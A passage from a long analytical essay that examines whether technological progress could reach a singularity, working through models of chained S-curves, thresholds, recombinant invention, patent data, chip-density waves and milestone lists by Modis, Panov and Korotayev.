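In a chain, the best technology available at the time does the work, so the envelope follows the largest of the curves instead of their sum. Let each successor have a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and let one arrive every T years. The envelope then grows exponentially:

E(t) = E₀ · 10^(t/T)

With an interval of 40 years, the envelope doubles about every 12 years on average. Neither the ripples within each interval nor the flattening of each curve changes this average.

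Shrinking the intervals changes the kind of growth. If the first interval is 40 years and each later one is half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to

40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 80 years

Infinitely many tenfold increases fit into 80 years, so the growth is singular. At a changeover with R years left, the level is (80/R)^3.3 times the starting level. This is steeper than a simple hyperbola, in which the level is proportional to 1/R.

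The table gives the year in which each successor reaches its ceiling.

| Successor | Height of ceiling | 40-year intervals | Halving intervals | Halving, with a 2-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3rd | 1,000 | 120 | 70 | 70 |
| 5th | 100,000 | 200 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 6th | 1 million | 240 | 78.75 | 79.5 |
| 10th | 10 billion | 400 | 79.9 | 87.5 |
| 20th | 10^20 | 800 | 79.9999 | 107.5 |
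| All | no limit | never | 80 | never |

If intervals cannot fall below two years, growth becomes exponential again after the fifth successor, but it is twenty times as fast as with 40-year intervals, and the envelope doubles about every seven months. This minimum interval corresponds to Ord's minimum generation time. Some such minimum seems unavoidable, because without one the twentieth interval would last 40 minutes, and people or machines would have to invent a technology, build it and bring it to its ceiling in that time.

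For a chain to produce a singularity, the curves themselves must also get steeper. If every technology starts out worse than the one it will replace, and none can more than double in a month, the envelope can't more than double in a month either, however many successors there are.

Infinitely many successors do not guarantee unlimited growth either. If the first raises the ceiling by 50%, the next by 25%, the next by 12.5% and so on, the envelope never exceeds 2.4 times its starting level, however quickly they arrive.

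A chain of S-curves can itself be an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, in which three or four generations of technology made up a single S-shaped rise. New curves replaced old ones for a time, as Kurzweil expects, but the overall curve still flattened, as Modis expects.

Many real transitions fall between adding and replacing. Hanson covers the range with one formula from economics:

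C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the ordinary sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is the larger of the two, as in a chain, and when a is very negative, C is the smaller. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which was sharp because farming mostly replaced hunting. He estimates it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which was much more gradual, perhaps partly because farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

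### Thresholds

So far, when the parts have improved smoothly, the whole has improved fairly smoothly too. The exception is a result that needs every part to be good enough, such as the touch-screen smartphone.

In the earlier example of five curves with midpoints ten years apart, a machine might work only when all five technologies have reached 90% of their ceilings. The last technology gets there 4.4 years after its midpoint, having gone from 80% to 90% in under two years. Anyone with the parts can then build the machine, which was impossible before. By that time the five curves add up to 490 out of a possible 500 and their total is growing by less than 1% a year, so someone who watched only the total would see mature technologies with little room to improve.

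The threshold doesn't need to be a strict rule. Suppose that a job takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them does.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If reliability follows a logistic curve with a width parameter of two years, going from 90% to 99% takes nearly five years, all while the curve is flattening. Over those years, the job goes from having almost no chance of success to being more likely than not to succeed. Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that small gains in single-step accuracy can similarly produce large gains in the length of task a language model can complete.

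Crossing a threshold makes the new result possible all at once, but the effects may take longer to appear because people still have to build and buy the machine. Adoption usually follows its own S-curve.

Thresholds can also explain why one curve starts only after another has risen. Hanson suggests that a faster kind of economic growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Suppose an economy takes 40 years to grow tenfold, and every tenfold increase lets it grow twice as fast. The next tenfold increase takes 20 years and the one after takes ten, which is the chain that becomes infinite after 80 years.

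In that chain, the halving of the intervals was an assumption. Here the intervals halve because the height of each curve determines when the next begins, which means the curves are no longer independent. It is hard to think of a reason the intervals would keep halving without some kind of feedback. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of ever faster kinds of growth, but took seriously the possibility of one more.

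### Which kinds of singularity are possible

| How the curves combine | Asymptote | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed number | No | Only if their steep parts coincide, or a small, fast part takes over |
| Multiplying a fixed number | No | Yes, if several rise together |
| Chain with fixed intervals | No | No, because the envelope keeps to its trend |
| Chain with intervals shrinking to zero | Yes, if the intervals have a finite total and the ceilings have no limit | Yes |
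| Chain with shrinking intervals and a minimum | No | Yes |
| Threshold that needs every part | No | Yes, in whatever needed the last part |

Prediction can fail in every row, because its success depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew all the curves and how they combine could predict even the date of the asymptote. Thresholds are the most likely to surprise a forecaster who follows only the overall trend, since the trend may be flattening when the last required part becomes available. None of these calculations can show whether technology will meet Vinge's stricter version, which requires greater-than-human minds.

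## Whether technologies speed one another up

A chain of S-curves has an asymptote only if the curves arrive faster and faster, and it is hard to see why they would unless progress on one makes the next start sooner. Kurzweil and Diamandis largely assume that technologies help one another in this way, while in Modis's examples they mostly displace one another.

To see how much such help can matter, suppose that two technologies, A and B, both start at 1, grow at 10% a year and have ceilings of 100. If they are independent, each takes about 68 years to climb from 10 to 99. Now let each one's growth rate also be proportional to the other's level:

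dA/dt = 0.1 · AB(1 − A/100)

dB/dt = 0.1 · AB(1 − B/100)

The two coupled technologies start at the same pace as before, but the climb from 10 to 99 now takes about 19 months. Both would become infinite in year ten if they had no ceilings, but with ceilings they still stop at 100. Coupling can therefore turn two gradual curves into an abrupt rise, but a vertical asymptote also requires progress to keep raising the ceilings.

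The best-developed theory of how technologies could speed one another up treats inventions as combinations of earlier inventions. Each new invention can be used in later ones, so the number of possible inventions grows as more are made.

### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman modeled invention as a process in which researchers pair existing ideas and test the results. He used the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, gives a numerical example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs work, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas.

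The table continues this example and adds two versions in which testing capacity is limited.

| Round | Ideas if people test every pair | Ideas with 20,000 tests a round | Ideas with 50 tests a round per existing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 4 | 607 | 519 | 472 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 719 | 708 |
| 6 | 18,888 | 919 | 1,062 |
| 7 | 1.8 million | 1,119 | 1,593 |

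With no limit on testing, the next round would bring the total to about 16 billion. With a fixed capacity of 20,000 tests, researchers find 200 new ideas a round from the fourth round on, so growth is linear. By round seven they have tested only about a sixth of the possible pairs, so a larger supply of untested pairs would not help. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of ideas, growth settles at 50% a round, which is exponential.

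Testing every pair of ideas soon becomes impossible. At the essay's assumed cost of $1 million per test, the entire output of the United States in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. The table's jump to 1.8 million ideas would require about 176 million tests.

Weitzman (1998) concluded in *Recombinant Growth* that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, because potential ideas are so abundant. His result depends on how the cost of testing potential ideas changes. If each test keeps costing about the same, growth eventually becomes exponential, because a richer economy can pay for proportionally more tests. If combining ideas becomes harder as they get more complicated, growth can stop. If combining them becomes easier, a singularity is possible, since the number of tests could then grow faster than the number of ideas.

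Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that technology speeds up innovation by letting people generate, test and communicate ideas with less effort. He estimates that couriers on horseback carried long-distance messages at about 0.03 bits per second, compared with billions through optical fibre. He extrapolates the general acceleration to a singularity around 2040. But faster communication speeds up only part of the work. In a drug trial, for example, doctors can share results quickly but still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

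### The TAP equation

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula based on this idea (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

M is the number of objects in existence, and μ is the share that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that become new objects. The sum runs over combinations of every size, from pairs up to all M objects.

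If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. Some of this growth is double counting, because the equation counts the same combinations again at every step. Without the repeats, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17, which is almost as explosive.

The reason for the blow-up is that one extra object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since each old combination now has a version that includes the new object. The next object therefore takes at most half as long to appear. If the first takes 100 steps, the total is at most

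100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 steps

This is the Solomonoff series again, so M has an asymptote in continuous time but stays finite in discrete steps.

Making combinations less likely to succeed only postpones the explosion. Cortês and colleagues ran simulations in which each extra ingredient made success 10, 100 or 1,000 times less likely. Starting from two, the number of objects passed ten billion after 18, 144 and 1,392 steps, respectively.

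Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution because it produces this long wait followed by a sudden rise. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was certain to produce a takeoff eventually. The model accounts for the takeoff better than for what followed. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a century, whereas growth in the model accelerates faster and faster after the takeoff.

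In one version of the equation, people can also improve objects one at a time, and growth is steadily exponential for a long period until combining objects becomes the main source of growth. In an example with 1% growth per step, this happens after about 210 steps, with essentially no sign of it in the curve beforehand. So an explosion could still follow a long record of steady exponential growth.

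The decisive assumption is that nobody has to test the combinations. The number of new objects depends only on how many combinations exist, and the equation has no term for inventors, laboratories or money. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work. Weitzman's argument implies that such a limit would end the explosion unless the number of inventors, or their speed, also grew explosively.

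### Inventions that go out of use

A combinatorial explosion can also fail because old inventions stop being useful for making new ones. Few engineers now build anything new from vacuum tubes. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) adds this ageing to a model in which each invention combines k earlier ones.

In one version, the usefulness of an old invention fades slowly and never quite reaches zero. If N is the number of inventions and γ measures how fast they fade, then

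dN/dt = cN^((1−γ)k)

where c is a constant. Growth is singular if (1 − γ)k is greater than 1. For inventions that combine two earlier ones, this means γ must be below ½. Inventions that combine three can tolerate faster ageing, up to γ = ⅔.

In the other version, an invention's usefulness fades exponentially, so inventors can draw only on a roughly fixed number of recent inventions. At first, while few inventions are old enough to have faded, growth looks hyperbolic, as if heading for a singularity. Later, new inventions arrive at a constant rate and growth becomes linear.

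This second result depends on the model measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions that have appeared since, rather than in years. Faster progress therefore makes everything obsolete sooner, which cancels the benefit of having more inventions. If inventions stayed useful for a fixed number of years, faster progress would leave more of them available at any time, and a singularity would again be possible. It is not obvious which assumption is more realistic. A new chip can make an old one obsolete within a few years, but screws remain useful despite all the inventions that have appeared since.

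### When only the best recipe matters

Counting inventions treats a candle and a light bulb as two useful sources of light, when the main benefit of the bulb is that it gives better light. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore assumes that people use only the best combination they have found. (This is the Charles Jones whose 1995 model of innovation underlies much of the work on AI feedback.)

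In his model, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, since each recipe either includes or leaves out each ingredient. The quality of each recipe is random. When the economist Paul Romer presented an early version of this arithmetic, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations would be bad, like chicken ice cream.

Suppose recipes become ten times rarer with each extra point of quality. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, the best of which will score about 6. Forty ingredients make about a trillion, the best of which will score about 12. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes, but it only doubles the quality of the best one because better recipes are so much rarer. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe therefore grows exponentially at the same rate.

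The result depends on how quickly excellent recipes become rare. The table assumes that N grows exponentially.

| Distribution of quality | Best recipe grows in line with | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (excellent recipes are extremely rare) | log N | Linear |
| Normal | √N | Exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential, as in the example | N | Exponential, at the same rate as N |
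| Lognormal | roughly e^√N | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto (excellent recipes are fairly common) | 2^(N/β), where β measures rarity | Faster still |

Even the last two rows have no vertical asymptote, because N and the number of recipes are both finite on every date. N grows because the number of researchers grows, and in this model the number of researchers depends on population. A singularity would occur only if better technology increased the supply of researchers, or their productivity, enough to make N infinite at a finite date.

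Jones also makes testing far easier than Weitzman does. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, yet researchers somehow learn the quality of all of them. With only 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets this as two stages: inventors rule out the hopeless combinations without effort, then do research only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work this way, saying that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. If each recipe instead needed even a quick test, there would soon be more tests than researchers could run, and progress would slow.

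### Combinations in patents and medicines

Patents are the usual source of data on these questions because the patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used these codes to study how inventors combined technologies in US patents from 1790 to 2010. New codes came to appear much more slowly, but inventors kept finding new combinations of existing technologies.

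Inventors still have many combinations left to try. The classification has more than 150,000 detailed categories, which make over 11 billion pairs, or nearly a thousand for every patent the United States has ever issued. This fits Weitzman's view that the supply of possible ideas doesn't limit invention.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, compare the growth of codes and patents. The number of codes rose in roughly a straight line until 1980, while the number of patents has risen exponentially since about 1860. They can reproduce this with a version of the TAP equation that treats patents as combinations of codes and has no singularity. The main difference from the original equation is that a new patent doesn't automatically become a new code for later patents to combine, so the feedback that makes growth explosive is missing.

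The codes may exaggerate this difference. The patent office creates a new category only when it needs one, but an engineer can build on any earlier patent, even one without its own category. Patents may therefore act as ingredients far more often than the model allows.

Old technologies seem to stay in use. Jones reports that Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new US patents. They also found that the share of patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades. The 80% figure counts against the version of the ageing model in which old inventions drop out completely, but we can infer little from it about how often inventors use the older ones, which γ measures.

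Medicines offer a cleaner test, because a chemist can list a drug's components without relying on a patent office. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs were new combinations of known groups, and only 13% contained a group no earlier drug in the data had used. In 44% of the new drugs, the company used for the first time a group that another company had introduced.

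In a model fitted to these data, if companies can't recombine groups, growth falls by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. So this field probably needs recombination to keep progressing. But the model produces sustained growth rather than an explosion, and the drugs all come from one field, so we can't tell from them whether one technology speeds up another.

### Whether progress in one field predicts progress in another

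Three studies use patents to test for links between fields. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used the citations in 1.8 million US patents to map which fields build on which. Their map, drawn from citations made between 1975 and 1994, helped predict patenting after 1995. A field tended to produce more patents if the fields it usually cited had recently been growing quickly.

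Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, tested forecasts on US patents from 1836 to 2017. They compared a forecast based only on a field's own history with one that also used the fields it depended on. The second was 20% better on average, and 28% better when it included the linked fields' actual growth during the forecast period. This is a demanding test because the forecasts covered years not used to fit the model.

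Feedback requires technologies to help each other, either directly or through other technologies. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for such feedback loops. They linked one field to another if patents in the first came before patents in the second, in the same region, more often than chance would explain. The results were consistent with a growing core of fields that all benefit from one another.

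Together, these studies make it hard to argue that technologies are independent, but they are weaker evidence that progress in one field causes progress in the next. A government programme for electronics might lead to patents in chips first and in computers a few years later, even if neither field helped the other. Citation data make this explanation less likely, since a citation is some evidence that one inventor built on another's work, but lawyers and patent examiners add many citations.

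Links between technologies accelerate progress only if the feedback paths have a combined strength greater than 1, and none of these studies measures that strength. There is no simple way to convert a 20% improvement in forecasts into a feedback strength. The long-run record suggests that the combined strength has been below 1. Patents have grown roughly exponentially over the past century, but the number of researchers also grew enormously. With a fixed number of researchers, patents would presumably have grown more slowly.

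Links between technologies can also have effects other than speeding them up. In a growth model by Donald (2025), knowledge spillovers between technologies mainly change which one leads, by letting clean energy catch up with fossil fuels. *Toward a new AI winter?* models a network of technologies that depend on one another and finds that the links can produce chaotic booms and busts.

### What patent counts measure

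Patent counts are best at showing which technologies inventors combine and which fields tend to move together. They are a much worse measure of how fast technology as a whole is improving, because many inventions are never patented, a minor adjustment counts as much as a breakthrough, and changes in law can make the total jump.

The 2014 paper by Solé and colleagues shows how misleading the total can be. They compared the yearly number of US patents with the number already in existence and found three periods. Growth was exponential during the Industrial Revolution, slower for most of the time since then, and faster from about 1980, when it was close to a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2027. They warned that patent office policies affected the data and that it was hard to decide which years to include.

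That hyperbola implied that by the start of 2026 there would be about twelve times as many US patents as in 2010, but the actual total has less than doubled. The published version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), does not include the forecast and says the model isn't meant to reproduce the patent series.

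Such dates are also very sensitive to the last observation. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example in which a hyperbola fitted to world population in Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one fitted in Napoleon's time only 30 years ahead.

Even a perfect count of valuable inventions would not measure how fast technology was improving, because that also depends on how much each one adds. Jones contrasts his model with an earlier one by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which each valuable idea raises productivity by a certain percentage on average. In Kortum's model, 40,000 such ideas a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985 would be enough for steady exponential growth. In Jones's model, which is based on recipes, each improvement is small compared with what already exists, so the same growth needs an exponentially rising number of ideas. Patents and academic papers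 have risen steeply, which favours Jones's model. If it is right, the number of inventions could explode while what technology can do grows at an ordinary rate.

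## Whether new curves have been arriving faster

A chain of S-curves speeds up only if new curves arrive at shorter intervals or raise the ceiling by larger factors. Patent counts show neither, but two other kinds of record might. Engineers have measured the performance of some technologies for decades, so one can date separate waves of improvement and check whether the gaps between them shrink. For longer periods, several researchers have listed turning points in the history of life and civilisation and fitted curves to the dates.

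### Waves in chip density

Moore's law counts the transistors on a chip, but a manufacturer can raise that number by making the chip larger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) therefore measures transistors per square millimetre. It uses the densest chip that Fairchild Semiconductor or Intel released each year between 1959 and 2013.

Over this period, chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Density doubled about every 17 months until the early 1970s and about every 33 months after that. Since growth rates add when quantities multiply, the number of transistors per chip doubled faster than density, every 14 months at first and every 25 months later.

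Two joined exponential trends fit density rather badly, because all the figures since 1999 lie well above the second trend. Two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, fit better, and six fit better still. With six S-curves, density typically rises about tenfold in six years and then barely changes for at least three. The last column below compares each S-curve's ceiling with the previous one's.

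| Midpoint of wave | Years since previous midpoint | Rise in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | – | – |
| 1972 | 6 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 8 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 11 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 8 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9 | 13-fold |

The waves did not arrive faster. The shortest gap was the first, and the rises showed no clear trend either. A chain like this produces a roughly exponential envelope. This one also had the lulls that Modis expects, but they took up about a third of the time, not half.

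The lulls may be partly a product of the method. To find starting values for the fit, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by at least four nearly flat years, so it was likely to find pauses. Six logistic curves also have 18 adjustable parameters, which is a lot for about fifty years of data. Six waves still scored better than two on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters. But if there were only two waves, there is only one gap between them, which can't show whether gaps are shrinking.

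Burg and Ausubel also fitted an S-curve through the six midpoints, which they called a speculative leap. It suggested that transistor density would level off after one or two more waves. One of those waves has probably arrived already. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. That is roughly eleven times the ceiling of the 2008 wave, though a different company made the chip, so it doesn't strictly belong to the same series.

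Technologies other than chips have also improved irregularly. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets, including printers and computer monitors. They found long periods without improvement, broken by sudden jumps, rather than the single S-curve that the standard account predicts for each technology. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once and others never crossed, whereas the standard account predicts that each new technology will start below its predecessor, cross it once and end above it.

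With steps this irregular, a few short gaps in a row are weak evidence that new curves are arriving faster. A forecaster would need many curves to tell a trend from chance, and few technologies have been through more than half a dozen.

### Records since the nineteenth century

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reaches a different conclusion using longer data series. It examines six measures of progress: information stored per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculation speed, and a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The series span several technologies, from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, and include only record-setting values.

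Statistical tests rejected steady exponential growth in all six because the doubling times had shortened. So the envelope did speed up, at least in information technology.

The data were not enough to identify the kind of acceleration. Nagy and colleagues tried a hyperbola, Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve and a pair of exponentials with a single break between them. All three are close together over the historical period but diverge widely after it. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The hyperbolas gave dates for a singularity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be useful.

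The version with one break deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it needs only a single acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines were starting to replace mechanical ones. If most of the acceleration happened then, that would fit both the steady arrival of later waves in chip density and Kurzweil's recent figures for computing power per dollar, which show roughly exponential growth. But Nagy and colleagues warn that someone who allows one change of trend has no good reason to rule out another.

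### Whether basic innovations cluster

Several curves could also produce an abrupt change by starting at about the same time, even if new curves arrived no more often on average than before. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that major innovations come in clusters and that these clusters set off long waves of economic growth.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested this in *Breaking the waves* with a yearly count of basic innovations. If innovations arrive independently at a given average rate, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. They defined clustering in several ways and found support only for the weakest, overdispersion, in which the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

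Overdispersion can still make several basic innovations in the same year more common than pure chance would suggest, though nobody could predict when the next such year will come. Suppose there is one basic innovation every two years on average. With a Poisson distribution, a year with three or more comes about once in 70 years. If the variance is twice the mean, such a year comes about once in 20 years, assuming a negative binomial distribution, the usual choice for such counts.

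de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, found more order. They fitted regular cycles to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found five, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. If these cycles are real, several could occasionally peak together and start an unusual number of curves at once. But the longest cycle could have repeated only three and a half times in 213 years, and five cycles of freely chosen length can follow a lot of random variation. The weaker result seems safer. Neither would show that innovations are becoming more frequent, since a clustered series can have a constant average.

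### Turning a list of events into a curve

The boldest claims about acceleration come from lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilisation. To turn a list of dates into a curve, someone has to decide what to plot.

In 2002 Modis compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet. Most were clusters of events. For example, one combined nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains the calculation. He takes a milestone's importance to be the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so that

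complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

By his dates, 123 years passed between the Industrial Revolution and the cluster that includes modern physics, radio and the aeroplane, another 50 before the nuclear and transistor cluster, and another 45 before the Internet. With the constant set to 1, the first three of these milestones added about 0.008, 0.020 and 0.022 to complexity. These values are calculated from the dates alone, with no separate measurement of complexity, so they show only how close together the milestones are.

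Modis adds up these values and fits a logistic curve to the running total. The curve's midpoint is at the 28th milestone, which he dates to about 1990, so the complexity each new milestone adds should now be at its peak and about to fall. An exponential fits the earlier values about as well and differs visibly only at the most recent one, so his forecast of a decline depends heavily on a single interval.

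Modis also offers a reason from physics to expect complexity to peak. Cream resting on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. By analogy, complexity should rise and then fall as a closed system becomes more disordered. But civilisation is not a closed system, since it gets constant energy from the sun, and Modis acknowledges that the world of his milestones is an open one. The analogy also gives no date for the peak, even for a closed system.

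### The same list with a singularity

Kurzweil used the same list in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change would keep accelerating. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, worked out what curve it follows when plotted against the calendar. He left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil's version did, and divided one by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year. The best fit was

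rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. Two hundred years before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone a century. Two thousand years before, it gives about one every thousand years. Each gap uses up roughly half of the time left, so infinitely many milestones fit in before 2029. This is the chain of halving intervals again.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a different list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Panov and Modis worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists, and Modis entirely on work in English. When Korotayev fitted the same kind of formula to Panov's list, he still got nearly the same curve, with the singularity in 2027.

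Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for describing the acceleration as exponential when it is hyperbolic. The disagreement is partly about the horizontal axis. If the gaps between milestones keep halving, complexity grows exponentially when plotted against milestone number, as Modis plots it, but hyperbolically when plotted against calendar time. Modis's exponential fit roughly halves each gap, so it also implies infinitely many milestones by about 2021, although he doesn't describe it this way.

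The table shows the predicted dates of the next milestones after the Internet under each fit. The hyperbola's dates come from applying Korotayev's formula one gap at a time, starting from 1995.

| Milestone after the Internet | Modis's logistic fit | Modis's exponential fit | Korotayev's hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
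| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

### What has happened since

In the paper on entropy, Modis wrote that there had been no milestone since the Internet, although the exponential fit had predicted five, and he counted this as support for the logistic fit. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and travel to Mars. He also reported two gloomier candidates from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer: people devastate other species and the environment, and then people disappear. The curve predicts only dates, so it fits either future equally well.

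Modis then changed his count. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses a new list of 14 milestones, all from human history, with AI as the latest. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023. By that count, the logistic fit's first forecast was ten years too late and the exponential fit's was 14 years too early. The exponential fit did worse overall because it also predicted four more milestones by 2021. The first forecast from Korotayev's hyperbola was 11 years too early, and the hyperbola predicted two more milestones by 2024.

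The new date affects the direction of the trend more than the score. On the new list, the gaps before and after the nuclear and transistor cluster were both 46 years, so the acceleration seemed to have ended. But the gap from the Internet to AI was 28 years. By Modis's measure, this means that the Internet added more complexity than any earlier milestone and that the acceleration had resumed.

Modis still expects a decline. His new curve puts the next milestone in about 2050, perhaps a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, which would add slightly less complexity than AI. But the peak, which was at the Internet on the old list, is now about 70% of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015. A peak that moves forward whenever a new milestone arrives has little value as a forecast. Modis accepts that choosing milestones is subjective and calls the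 method a heuristic, not a precise measure.

Korotayev doesn't expect an infinite rate of change either. He reads 2027 and 2029 as turning points, after which the acceleration will give way to a long slowdown, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. His main reason is that world population followed a similar hyperbola and left it decades before its asymptote. A hyperbola alone can't support this reading, because it has no turning point and its asymptote shows only that the trend must break before a certain date. Slower growth, a steady rate or a collapse could follow.

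The dates also vary more than the close agreement between 2027 and 2029 suggests. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from a similar list. Heylighen extrapolated to about 2040. In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked*, Korotayev said that the singularity had already occurred in 2018, that the world was now decelerating, and that another wave of acceleration would start in 2030 and reach a singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. A theory that allows for both a slowdown now and a new acceleration within a few years is hard to refute with anything that happens this decade.

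The predicted singularity date depends heavily on the last few gaps. If we accept Korotayev's constant of 2.054, we can calculate the date from any single gap. The gap after the Industrial Revolution gives 2032, the one after modern physics gives 2003, and the one after the transistor gives 2042. The fit explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but those rates range from billions of years per milestone to a few decades. Over such a wide range, even a fit this close can't distinguish a singularity in 2029 from one twenty years earlier or later.

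### Are recent events over-counted?

The usual objection to these lists is that people remember recent events in more detail, so they list more of them. This could produce a hyperbola without any real acceleration.

If someone picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, because that spacing feels natural, each gap is half as long as the one before, and the gaps shrink to zero at the present. The list produces a hyperbola whose asymptote is the year in which the person wrote it. Someone who chose events the same way in 1200 would have found a singularity in 1200. Modis took the year 2000 as the present, and Panov's list appeared in the early 2000s. The lists span billions of years, so 2004, 2027 and 2029 are all practically the date of compilation.

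Korotayev seriously doubted how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones, but he changed his mind when two independent lists produced almost identical curves. Their independence rules out copying but, as with Kurzweil's 14 lists, not a habit that all compilers share. The two lists have little in common for most of the time between the first complex animals and modern humans. If different events yield the same curve, its shape may depend more on how people space events than on the events themselves.

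Combining or separating events affects the result just as much. Modis put the transistor (1947) and the structure of DNA (1953) in the same milestone. If he had counted them separately, they would have been six years apart, and the transistor's complexity would have been more than seven times that of the combined cluster. Someone who split up events throughout the twentieth century this way could make the acceleration as steep as they liked. Older milestones also cover long periods, but the fossil record often gives no way to separate the events within them.

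There is also a bias against recent events. An event's importance depends on its consequences, which take time to appear, so a cautious compiler will leave out the last couple of decades. Modis at first saw no milestone after 1995, but soon recognised one from 2023. He may later add smartphones or gene editing. The apparent pause after 1995 is therefore no better as evidence than the acceleration before it.

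The acceleration may still be real. Almost everyone would agree that more changed between 1800 and 2000 than between 1000 and 1200. But finding out how fast the pace has risen, and whether it is still rising, requires a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events.

### Growth modes

Hanson fitted four exponentials to the history of world output and calls them growth modes. The first two were hunting and farming. Output doubled every 58 years in the third, and it doubles every 15 years in the fourth, which is the present one.

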